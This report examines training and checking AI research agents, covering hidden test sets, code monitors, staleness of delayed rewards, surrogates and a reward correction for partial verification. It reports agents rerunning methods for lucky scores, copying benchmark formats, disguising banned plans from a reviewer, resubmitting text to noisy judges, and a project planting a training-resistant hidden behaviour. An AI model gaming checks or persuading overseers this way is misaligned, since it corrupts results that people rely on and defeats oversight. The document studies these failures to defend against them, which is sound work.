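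In the unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only half a point. According to Anthropic's summary, its staff tried the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as one they list with a score of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tried on a production model. Wen and colleagues also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

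### Hiding the final test

Anthropic's fellows programme followed this with a study designed to make gaming harder. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed could train a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor.

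The agents worked towards three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − starting score)/(1 − starting score).

It then combined these shares using the geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

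Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark for each behaviour entirely secret. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and the operating system blocked access to its data. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results. One monitor model checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

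The method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues took whichever leading method had done best on the secret benchmark and tested it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The chosen methods also did better than the untrained model in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Those conversations are the cleanest test in the main study because nobody had used them to choose the methods.

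A monitor that read the agents' full records after the runs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Only one case reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4 percent is a lower bound, since the monitor could have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent trained for a long time on such scores might try harder to avoid it.

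The checks may also have missed some damage. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but with only 200 to 300 questions per ability, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on a test of following instructions dropped for all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each drop on its own was small enough to be chance, so every method passed. Together, the ten drops suggest a real decline, which a reward based on the pass mark would not have penalized.

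### Resubmitting until lucky

Agents behaved worse when scores were less protected. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a team at Arcadia Impact, which has its own alignment researchers, describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. Each project usually ran for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

The agents in the first project taught a model to associate invented bundles of concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the project had gone well. The team then questioned copies of the agents about their goals at various points during the run. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided the score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions in the hope that one would get a lucky score.

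If random error in the score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of ten identical submissions should score about 1.5σ above its true quality, and the best of 100 about 2.5σ. A developer can remove this gain by retesting the top submission once on fresh data and rewarding only the new score.

The third project had no objective check. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread to AI safety researchers, and language models judged the result. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the judges could give the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it. The team asked them to try new things, changed the scoring weights and supplied a human researcher's draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. A second attempt with a different Claude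 model had the same outcome. Since the score was a judge's opinion of the text, this is closer to gaming a reward for acceptance than a reward for verified results. The team also suspects that asking for only one side of an argument encouraged the bad behaviour.

The second project went best, although its score was nearly useless. The agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that further training wouldn't remove it. Their first methods already earned the maximum score, so they designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. The agents behaved much the same way in a repeat run. The team thinks that because the agents couldn't raise the score, they were free to work on what it was meant to measure. One task run twice is weak evidence for that explanation, but the result fits the view that a strong incentive to raise an imperfect score can make research worse.

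### Settling on safe ideas

A trained AI researcher can also disappoint its developers without cheating. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to propose improvements in two areas, rewarding each idea for its measured performance when executed. In one area, the ideas were ways to train a small model in mathematics, and the reward was that model's accuracy. Over 40 rounds of training, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. The final average was still well below the 0.480 that the original method achieved unchanged, partly because ideas whose code failed received 0.

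In the other area, the ideas were for training a small language model from scratch. Two simple ideas gradually became more common, rising from 51 of 128 proposals at the start to 119 at the end. One replaced a standard component of the small model with a similar one, and the other averaged its weights over recent stages of training. The model proposing the ideas also spent less time reasoning before each proposal. Longer reasoning had tended to precede ideas whose code failed, so Si and colleagues think the model learned to avoid complicated ideas.

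The reward may have encouraged this because it scored each idea separately, while the value of research often comes from the best result. Suppose a safe idea is always worth 1, and a bold one is worth 5 with a 10 percent chance and otherwise nothing. The safe idea has the higher expected reward, 1 against 0.5, so training favours it. But a laboratory that needed only the best result and had the resources to test 128 independent bold ideas would do better with those, because at least one would almost certainly be worth 5.

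Si and colleagues briefly tried penalising similar ideas and rewarding longer reasoning, but saw no clear early gains and stopped. Using results without changing the model's weights worked better. When Si and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 its earlier ideas and their results and asked for new ones, it found a method that raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent within ten rounds. The comparison isn't direct, because Claude and Qwen are different models. Even without training on rewards, agents in Anthropic's April project quickly settled on similar ideas unless each received a different starting point.

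### What makes a check independent

An agent can game a test even if the answers are kept secret. The agents in Anthropic's April project couldn't see the test answers, but every score they received revealed something about those answers. A training reward reveals information in the same way, even if the model never sees it as a number, because each update makes the model's behaviour fit the test a little better. A developer therefore needs to replace hidden tests from time to time and keep some out of the reward altogether. The AI researcher also shouldn't be able to choose or alter the test, or it may learn to write easy ones, as the model in the MONA experiment did.

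Replication by someone else guards against lucky runs and incomplete descriptions, but the replicator needs to be different enough to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses a certain flaw 20 percent of the time. All three will miss it 0.8 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they share the same blind spot. Copies of one model may largely share blind spots, since Arcadia's repeat runs reproduced the same strategies and failures.

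*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends this concern to agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone. It argues that much alignment research has no clear criteria for success and that people judge it in systematically flawed ways, so errors can go undetected. Even correct findings could together lead to an overconfident conclusion that a system is safe. Repeating each experiment wouldn't catch that mistake, so someone independent also has to check whether the conclusion follows from the experiments.

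The last requirement is to test a result at the scale at which people will use it. Si and colleagues didn't check whether their best ideas work on larger models. Chen and colleagues did, but they haven't tested whether the improvements last through the extensive further training on other tasks that a production model would normally go through. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score in simulated conversations reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on those same conversations, so the result still needs to be checked with a test that wasn't used in the search.

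## How long can verification take before the signal loses its value?

Jain and his co-authors needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Cursor's code-suggestion model and collect programmers' responses for the next update. An independent replication of a research result might take 90 days, enough time for 1,080 model updates on a two-hour cycle.

During a long verification lag, the policy changes, other events affect the result, and the developer may switch to a newer model. Long lags also lead training to favour research that finishes quickly. None of these problems depends only on the length of the lag, so a developer can reduce some of them without speeding up the check.

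### Learning from an older version's proposals

The usual update estimates how a small change to the policy's weights would change its average reward. The estimate is correct only if the current policy generated the outputs it uses. Once the developer updates the policy, stored outputs come from an older version, and researchers call them stale or off-policy.

An importance weight corrects for this by multiplying each output's reward by the probability the current policy gives that output, divided by the probability the older version gave it. If the older version would write a proposal 2 percent of the time and the current one 4 percent, the proposal's reward counts double. The weighted rewards give the right estimate when averaged over enough outputs.

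The number of outputs needed can be enormous, because a few proposals with very large weights can dominate the update. A proposal's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model writes in. For a 1,000-token proposal, the weight is about 21,000 if each token has become 1 percent more likely and about 0.00004 if each has become 1 percent less likely.

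Developers usually weight each token separately and limit the weights. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with the average of its group, typically stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the older version of the model leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. These limits make training steadier, but the estimate is no longer correct on average. Weighting cannot help with a kind of proposal that the older version never wrote, because the stored data contain no results for it.

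### How stale can training data be?

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems, where a program can check an answer at once. Researchers delay the data on purpose because many training systems are asynchronous: they generate new outputs while the model is still learning from earlier ones. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) note in *Prosperity Before Collapse* that a single attempt at a software task can take over 100 minutes, so waiting for every attempt to finish would leave expensive hardware idle.

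Zheng and colleagues stored each output for at least 256 updates before training on it. They compared GRPO with their own method, M2PO, by average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, stale data | M2PO, stale data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
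| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

The stale data still contained useful information, but GRPO's limit blocked much of it. The blocked tokens were often ones the model was uncertain about, such as "thus" or "verify" at the start of a reasoning step. When Zheng and colleagues removed the limit, the model at first learned well, sometimes as well as with fresh data, but training then collapsed. M2PO instead squares the logarithm of each token's ratio and leaves out the most extreme tokens until the average square falls below 0.04.

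These scores come from the best version saved during each run, chosen using the same eight benchmarks, so they would not show a later decline. When Zheng and colleagues tried other methods on a small Llama model at this delay, most broke down early in training.

Other experiments found that stale data can be useful if handled carefully. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to a narrow class of updates that make tokens even less likely when the current policy already produces them much less often than the older one did. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch of outputs rose from 4 to 16. The paper's correction improved the results at each level but didn't prevent the decline.

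The size of the updates matters as well as their number. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models without extra correction for stale data. They varied S, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generated the outputs, and η, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In the main experiment, training was stable when S × η was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the delay therefore required roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable.

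A smaller reduction in the learning rate only postponed the collapse. With S at 32, training collapsed after 32 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 updates at 10⁻⁷, but remained stable after about 1,400 updates at 8 × 10⁻⁸. Some runs improved before collapsing, so early progress doesn't show that a delay is safe. If the same rule held for a delay of 1,080 updates, the stable rate would have to be about 34 times lower. That is a long extrapolation from tests with S no higher than 32, but it suggests that a model trained without correction would learn very slowly from a 90-day replication.

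*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) shows how easily such experiments can mislead. Pan trained a small model on school mathematics problems, using answers from a copy of the model that was refreshed every 96 updates. Without correction, accuracy peaked at 73 to 74 percent and ended between 10 and 28 percent. With importance weights capped at 2, it ended between 76 and 79 percent. In a second training system, importance weighting at first seemed to fail completely, but the cause was repeated data rather than stale data. The program that simulated the delay had reused its first batch of answers for 33 updates. Once Pan gave every update a new batch, the model learned steadily.

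If a model were updated every two hours, the 256-update delay in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues would be about three weeks. Results from a 90-day replication would be more than four times as stale, and research proposals are much less uniform than mathematics answers. A developer could avoid staleness by collecting many proposals from one version of the model and leaving it unchanged until all the results arrived. But at 90 days per round, the 40 rounds of training that Si and colleagues ran on executed ideas would take almost ten years.

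### Which decision deserves the credit?

A developer can easily record which proposal led to which result, but will find it harder to tell whether a project succeeded because of its central idea, a choice of dataset in the second week, or somebody else's bug fix.

A standard approach to this problem, the actor-critic method, trains a second network to predict future reward and gives an action most credit for what happens soon after it. Hindsight methods work backward from the outcome. If a policy takes an action half the time, but took it in 80 percent of the cases that ended with a particular reward, these methods multiply the action's credit for that reward by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, however much time passed between the action and the reward.

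In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) varied delay and noise separately in a simple game. A fruit falls for 39 steps, and the player moves a paddle to catch it, earning 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. The paddle freezes after a set number of steps, and an earlier freeze means a longer delay between the last useful move and the result. The noise is a random reward, unrelated to the catch, that the player receives at every step before the last.

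When these random rewards were 1.5 or −1.5 and the paddle froze after four steps, the actor-critic method failed almost entirely, while the hindsight method did well. The actor-critic method became competitive under the same noise when the paddle could move throughout the game. With random rewards of only 0.5 or −0.5, the actor-critic method was the best at nearly every delay. Delay was therefore most harmful when combined with noise. In the noisier version, the random rewards typically added up to about 9 in either direction, while a catch was worth only 2 more than a miss.

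This suggests that a developer with a long verification lag should avoid interim rewards that are poor predictors of the final result. Averaging over several similar projects would also reduce the influence of luck. But the players in these experiments took up to a million steps, and a laboratory would have far fewer verified projects to learn from.

Stale data is also a problem for hindsight methods. The model that links actions to outcomes has to change as the policy changes, so developers typically train it only on recent experience. Ramesh and colleagues note that it can't reliably use stored data. If results take 90 days to arrive, the most recent experience has none yet. The method did much worse than actor-critic in a simulated spacecraft landing, where feedback came quickly but each reward depended on several factors at once.

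*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* used a judge model to divide credit among the agent's turns. The judge read the complete record of each attempt three times, and training used the average of the three credit assignments. This method doesn't require a separate hindsight model, but it relies on the judge's assessment of which steps mattered.

### When a newer model has taken over

A reward that arrives late has little direct use if nobody plans to train or run the old policy again. Anthropic's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the April 2026 project and on Claude Opus 4.8 in the August follow-up. The replication paper used Claude Opus 4.7 to write its grading rubrics, Opus 4.8 as a competitor and Opus 5 to analyse some of the results. Publication dates give only a rough idea of how quickly models change, but a check that takes three or four months could easily finish after a newer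 model has replaced the one that proposed the work.

The proposal and its result can still be useful for training the next model, or for training a reward model that predicts which projects will succeed. Training a reward model this way doesn't require importance weights, because it learns to predict the results of proposals regardless of which model wrote them. But its training examples must resemble the proposals it will judge, and older examples are less likely to resemble them as the AI researcher changes.

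Some skills may also outlast a change of model. The replication agent, Faraday, directed another AI system that wrote code for it. Faraday learned mostly with GPT-5.4 mini as the coder, and its performance rose when its developers substituted a stronger coding system without changing Faraday's trained policy. A result can lose value even if the skill doesn't, for example if a project finds a fix for a weakness that the next model doesn't have.

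### A bias towards quick projects

Suppose a quick project is worth 1 and takes 5 days to verify, while a slow one is worth 3 and takes 120 days. If the developer discounts rewards by 1 percent a day, the quick project earns 0.95 and the slow one 0.90. Without the discount, the slow project would earn more, but a 90-day training run would still end before that reward arrived, so the policy would learn only from projects verified before the run ended.

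Something similar happens within ordinary training. In *DORA* (2026), a study of an asynchronous training system, outputs that arrived one update late had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for the others. They were correct less often (55.6 percent versus 58.9 percent), but the difference disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. The late outputs came from harder problems, so discarding them to keep the data fresh would also discard difficult work. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) also warns that asynchronous training can become biased towards shorter, easier examples.

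The economists Budish, Roin and Williams found evidence of this bias in human research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A trial of a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer. This takes much less time for patients with advanced cancer, who often survive for only months, than for patients with early cancer or people trying to prevent the disease. Budish and colleagues found that companies invested less in research on cancers whose patients survived longer.

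Companies might have had other reasons to concentrate on advanced cancer, such as greater medical need. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at blood cancers, where regulators have long accepted early measurements, such as blood counts, in place of survival. Trials could be short even if patients lived for a long time, and the bias against long-surviving patients did not appear. The bias was also weaker in publicly funded trials than in private ones. The researchers estimated that the delays had led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone.

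Part of this bias comes from patents, which often start to run before a trial begins, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. An AI researcher's reward doesn't expire unless the developer sets an expiry date. The other cause that Budish and colleagues consider is placing too little value on distant results, which also applies directly to a training run that discounts late rewards or ends before they arrive.

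A developer could reduce the bias by comparing projects only with others that take about as long to verify. For example, it would score each project in a group of eight 90-day projects against that group's average, and score quick projects in separate groups. The policy would learn to choose better slow projects, but not when a slow project is worth more than a quick one, so people would have to decide how much of each to fund.

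### What delay costs in theory

Mathematicians judge a learner by its regret, the difference between the total reward from the best fixed choice and the total the learner earns. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the effect of delay on regret depends on how the rewards are generated.

In a stable environment, where each option's average reward stays constant, delay adds a limited amount to the regret because the learner makes extra mistakes only while waiting for results. In the invented example, proposal B is 40 percentage points less likely to succeed than proposal A. If the learner never has more than 100 proposals awaiting results, the delay reduces the number of successes by at most about 0.4 × 100 = 40, even if the learner chooses thousands of projects.

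In an adversarial environment, rewards can change in any way, as if an opponent had chosen them, so a result may no longer be useful for the next choice by the time it arrives. In the standard case, delay multiplies Joulani and colleagues' bound on regret by about √(d + 1), where d is the number of choices made before each result arrives. If d is 99, the bound is about ten times as large as it is without delay.

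Later work narrowed this gap for learners who see only the result of the option they chose. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) proved a bound that grows roughly with √((K + d)T), where K is the number of options, d is the delay, counted in choices, and T is the total number of choices. A delay of 100 makes the bound about seven times as large when there are two options, but only about 1.4 times as large when there are 100, because the learner already needs a long time to try that many options.

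Research probably lies between a stable environment and one controlled by an opponent. Whether a method works on a fixed benchmark doesn't change while someone checks it, so a late result is still true. But the value of proposing another similar project does change, because other researchers take the obvious ideas and new models make some questions irrelevant. These changes are rarely as bad as an opponent could make them, and research on lasting questions is probably closer to the stable case.

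The bounds also assume a fixed list of options, whereas a language model can write new proposals and generalise from one to another. They are most useful for showing what the loss from delay depends on, which in both cases is the number of decisions the learner makes before the results arrive. A laboratory that approves five large projects during a 90-day wait therefore has less to lose from delay than one that approves 5,000 small ones of similar total value.

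### Using early measurements

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a late result. *The Surrogate Index*, by Athey, Chetty and colleagues, combines several surrogates. Researchers take past cases with known early measurements and final outcomes, and estimate the average outcome for each combination of measurements. They then use these estimates to predict the outcomes of new cases as soon as the early measurements arrive. For a job-training programme in California, the method used employment in the first year and a half to estimate its effect on employment over nine years.

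The key assumption is that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the surrogates, which are the early measurements. Once these are known, whether someone received the treatment should not change the expected outcome. The relationship between the early measurements and the outcome must also be the same in new cases as in old ones.

The two invented proposals show how the first assumption can fail. As before, a pilot experiment is positive for 80 percent of projects that would succeed and 20 percent of those that would fail. If half of all past projects succeeded, the chance of success was 80 percent after a positive pilot and 20 percent after a negative one, so the surrogate index scores each project at 0.8 or 0.2. Proposal A has a positive pilot 56 percent of the time, so it scores 0.54 on average, and B scores 0.39. The order is right, but the true chances are 0.6 and 0.2,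 so the difference between the average scores is only about a third of the true difference. The pilot doesn't capture everything that makes A better. After a positive pilot, A has an 86 percent chance of success and B has only a 50 percent chance.

Training on the index can make it fail completely. If the AI researcher runs B's pilot three times and reports only the best run, B's average score rises to 0.55, which is higher than A's would be if reported honestly. The index was accurate for past projects because the researchers who ran them had not been trained to raise it. Some agents in Anthropic's April project raised their scores similarly.

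Besides not letting the AI researcher run the pilots, a developer can make surrogates more reliable by combining measurements that are hard to improve without improving the project into an index. The developer also needs to compare the index regularly with new final results, because an index that predicted the results of last year's proposals may stop doing so once the policy has learned to score well on it.

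### Learning from research that is already finished

Another way to avoid waiting is to train on past research, whose results are already available. For *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 17,771 machine-learning papers. They used papers from 2024 for training and papers from 2025 as the future the model had to predict.

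Wang and colleagues trained three models to write research proposals from a research question and earlier papers, with reasoning at each stage. A language model built each of the 2,823 training examples from a published paper. It wrote a research question that left out the paper's main ideas, selected earlier papers that had probably inspired the work, and wrote a proposal that might have preceded it.

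Each new proposal received a Future Alignment Score. A search finds the ten papers from 2025 most similar to the proposal, another language model rates how well each matches it, and the highest rating becomes the score. Training raised the largest model's average from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100, a gain of 10.6 percent over prompting alone. The two smaller models gained 4.6 and 5.2 percent. Experimental plans improved least, and for one model their score fell from 55.0 to 51.9.

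Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of the largest model's proposals with proposals derived from real papers. The students preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the paper's 25 times, with ten ties. Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent carry out two of the model's proposals, and both led to improvements. This is encouraging, but two projects are too few to estimate how often such proposals succeed.

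The score measures whether a proposal resembles work that researchers later published at a major conference. As with the matches in *HindSight*, a resemblance doesn't show that the idea was correct. Reviewers accepted those papers, so the score partly predicts what the field will accept. A sound idea that nobody pursued would score badly. Taking the best of ten matches may also favour proposals in crowded areas, where some paper is likely to be similar.

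Tong and colleagues trained the judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* on citations, which have much the same limitation. Citations measure influence better than a single reviewer's opinion does, but scientists also cite work because it is famous, convenient or wrong. A policy rewarded by such a judge would learn to propose ideas that attract attention.

Faraday's training is closer to verification because the agent has to run experiments. Its developers made 310 tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, one figure of results is hidden from the agent, which has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce the finding, on a smaller scale if necessary. The judge model then has ten minutes to score the attempt, so the reward arrives within hours even if the original research took years.

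On 68 test tasks from areas outside its training, Faraday's average score was 6 percent higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5's. The judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, at 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.30. The tasks were unusually hard to judge because the developers had picked the ones on which two versions of the judge disagreed most.

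This signal measures skill in carrying out research someone else has chosen. Part of the score depends on how closely the new figure matches the published one and how well it supports the paper's claim. If the original finding was wrong, an honest replication could lose points. The one-hour limit could also favour skills that matter most in short projects. When the developers gave the agents more time and computing power for eight larger replications, Faraday beat Claude on five, which is too few to rule out chance.

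Wen and colleagues trained their predictor on measured performance, which, of the historical signals covered here, is the best evidence of whether an idea works. Those measurements are still an incomplete record, because researchers publish few of the ideas that fail.

### How long is too long?

The acceptable lag depends on what the developer wants to do with the result. If the developer uses it to reward the policy directly, it has to arrive before the policy has changed too much. A developer who updates the policy weekly would make about 13 updates during a 90-day replication, which is well within the range where training that corrects for the lag has worked on mathematics problems. Updating every two hours would put the same replication far outside that range. Cursor keeps the training cycle for its coding agent to about five hours, so that the data comes from the model being trained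 or a nearly identical one. Even then, Cursor finds the signal noisy and needs large batches to make progress.

A result that arrives much later can still help train a predictor, as long as the reasons projects succeed haven't changed. A laboratory could test this on its own records by training one predictor on all the results available when each project was proposed, and another only on results that were already 90 days old by then. If the second were almost as accurate, a 90-day lag would do little harm. If it were much worse, the laboratory would need faster checks or better surrogates.

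A result may still be useful after the model that proposed the work is retired. If projects that scored well on an early measurement start failing to replicate, the developer can stop rewarding that measurement before the next model learns to exploit it.

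## What does it cost to verify only a few results?

Even a quick check can take too much computing to run on every proposal. Si and colleagues trained a model on the measured performance of its ideas. In one research area, each round of training tested 256 ideas on 256 graphics processors (GPUs). In the other, each round tested 128 ideas on eight GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs in total. Each of these 128 tests trained a small language model for up to 25 minutes, so one round could take about 427 GPU-hours, and all 68 rounds about 29,000. Tests on a production model would take far more computing.

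A laboratory could save money by checking the results of only some proposals. The share it checks is the verified fraction, q. If q is 0.1, the laboratory runs a tenth as many tests, but it has to decide how to reward the other 90% of proposals, whose results it never learns.

### Correcting an early prediction

Let Y be the verified result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let f be an early prediction of Y, such as the overseers' score on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is checked at random with probability q. Let Z be 1 if it is checked and 0 if it isn't.

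The obvious reward is Y when a result is checked and f when it isn't. This averages (1 − q)f + qY, so when q is 0.1 it is mostly an acceptance reward. An AI researcher that raised f by 0.1 by writing a more confident summary would still gain 0.09 on average.

A corrected reward avoids this problem:

G = f + (Z/q)(Y − f).

Without a check, the AI researcher receives f. After a check, it receives f plus the prediction's error, Y − f, divided by q. Dividing by q makes up for the errors in similar proposals that nobody checked. Because Z is 1 with probability q, the average of Z/q is 1. For any given proposal, the average of G over the random draw is therefore f + (Y − f) = Y, however bad the prediction is.

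The price is a noisier reward. For a given proposal, only Z/q is random, and its variance is q(1 − q)/q² = (1 − q)/q. G therefore varies around Y with variance ((1 − q)/q)(Y − f)². Averaging this over all proposals and adding the variance of Y itself gives

Var(G) = Var(Y) + ((1 − q)/q) × E[(Y − f)²],

where E[(Y − f)²] is the mean squared error of the predictions.

Suppose that 20 percent of projects succeed and the laboratory checks one in ten. Overseers could simply give every proposal a 20 percent chance of success. More accurate overseers would recognise the half of the proposals that have no chance and correctly give the rest a 40 percent chance. Overconfident overseers would give every proposal an 80 percent chance.

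| | Mean squared error | Variance of the reward | Variance × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result checked (q = 1) | not needed | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| One in ten checked, constant prediction | 0.16 | 1.60 | 0.16 |
| One in ten checked, better prediction | 0.12 | 1.24 | 0.124 |
| One in ten checked, overconfident prediction | 0.52 | 4.84 | 0.484 |

The last column compares the noise for the same number of checks. The variance of an average is the variance of one reward divided by the number of rewards. With a constant prediction, checking 100 of 1,000 proposals gives an average reward with a variance of 1.60/1,000. This equals 0.16/100, the variance when the laboratory checks all of 100 proposals. The laboratory therefore needs the same number of checks but ten times as many proposals. With the better prediction, 775 proposals and about 78 checks would give the same variance.

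This is a good trade when proposals are cheap, since a language model can write 1,000 of them for much less than the cost of 100 experiments. But each proposal also needs a prediction. If overseers spent 15 minutes on each one, scoring 1,000 proposals would take them 250 hours, compared with 25 hours for 100. Their predictions would save only 22 checks in this example, so a reward model or even a constant might be a better source of predictions unless the checks are very expensive.

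Statisticians developed this formula to estimate averages, not to train models. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. It averages all the predictions, then subtracts the average error found in the cases with trusted measurements. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) writes the estimate as an average of terms like G and shows that it matches the prediction-powered estimate when every case is equally likely to be checked. Neither method assumes that the predictions are accurate. In its basic form, prediction-powered inference requires that the measured cases come from the same population as the rest, and that nobody used the results of those cases to make the predictions. A developer can retrain the predictor on past results, but has to finalize each new prediction before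 checking it.

### What exaggeration earns

Suppose an AI researcher persuades overseers to predict 0.8 for a project with a 20 percent chance of success. The researcher receives 0.8 without a check, 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 after a verified success and 0.8 − 10 × 0.8 = −7.2 after a verified failure. With a 10 percent chance of a check, its average reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.2 × 2.8 − 0.8 × 7.2) = 0.2, the same as for an honest prediction. Even if the overseers never notice the exaggeration, it doesn't raise the average reward, because occasional large penalties cancel the small gains.

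The inflation does add noise. If every proposal were this inflated, the variance would be the 4.84 in the table, and the laboratory would need about three times as many checks to learn as well as it would with a constant prediction. Training would be slower, but it would not teach the AI researcher to be more persuasive.

### How the correction can fail

Developers often limit extreme rewards to keep training stable, which removes much of the penalty for exaggeration. If rewards must stay between −1 and 1, the inflated prediction of 0.8 earns an average of 0.66, while the honest prediction of 0.2 earns 0.12.

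Dividing by a group's standard deviation has a similar effect. Suppose one proposal in a group of eight has the inflated prediction, the other seven have honest ones, and all eight have a 20 percent chance of success. With q at 0.1, there is a 43 percent chance that the laboratory checks none of them, in which case the inflated proposal gets a weight of +2.65. There is only an 8 percent chance that the laboratory checks the inflated proposal and finds that it failed, and its weight can't go below −2.65 however large the penalty is. The inflated proposal therefore gains on average. A developer can prevent this by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) does this to keep its rewards on their original scale.

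The developer also has to know the true chance of a check. If the formula uses 10 percent but staff complete checks on only 5 percent of proposals, the average reward is 0.5f + 0.5Y, and the AI researcher recovers half the gain from persuasion. The error could be worse if staff tend to abandon checks on projects that seem to be failing. The AI researcher also must not be able to predict which proposals will be checked, or it could exaggerate only in the others.

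Finally, the correction works on average, and a training run may be too short for the errors to average out. If q is 0.001, there is a 37 percent chance that none of 1,000 proposals is checked, so that every reward is just the prediction. Even with more frequent checks, a small bias can take hundreds of proposals to detect. When 20 percent of projects succeed, the average of Y over n checks has a typical error of 0.4/√n. If a style of writing inflates otherwise constant predictions by 0.1, the bias is twice the typical error after 64 checks, which takes about 640 proposals in that style when q is 0.1.

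### Proposals that nobody carries out

The correction also works only if every proposal has some chance of being checked, and rejected proposals usually have none. Suppose proposal A has a 60 percent chance of success, but overseers score it 0.1 and reject it. Its reward stays at 0.1. If a more persuasive summary got it accepted, random checks would raise its average reward to 0.6. So getting a proposal accepted can still raise its reward, even though exaggerating an accepted proposal's score does not.

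Missing results also distort what the laboratory learns about its overseers. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty in judges' bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Released defendants aren't a random sample, and the judge may have noticed something the records leave out, such as behaviour in the courtroom. An algorithm that makes accurate predictions for released defendants could therefore make poor ones for those who were jailed.

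Doctors have long called a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a diagnostic test can seem more or less accurate than it is if only some patients get the definitive examination.

When a laboratory checks results only from accepted proposals, the success rate for all proposals can remain very uncertain. Suppose overseers accept 400 of 1,000 proposals, and half of the accepted projects succeed. The success rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 20 percent, if none of the rejected projects would have succeeded, to 80 percent, if all of them would have. Checking the accepted projects more carefully doesn't narrow this range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that selection is effectively random among cases with the same recorded features,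 and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. Without these assumptions, it can provide only a range.

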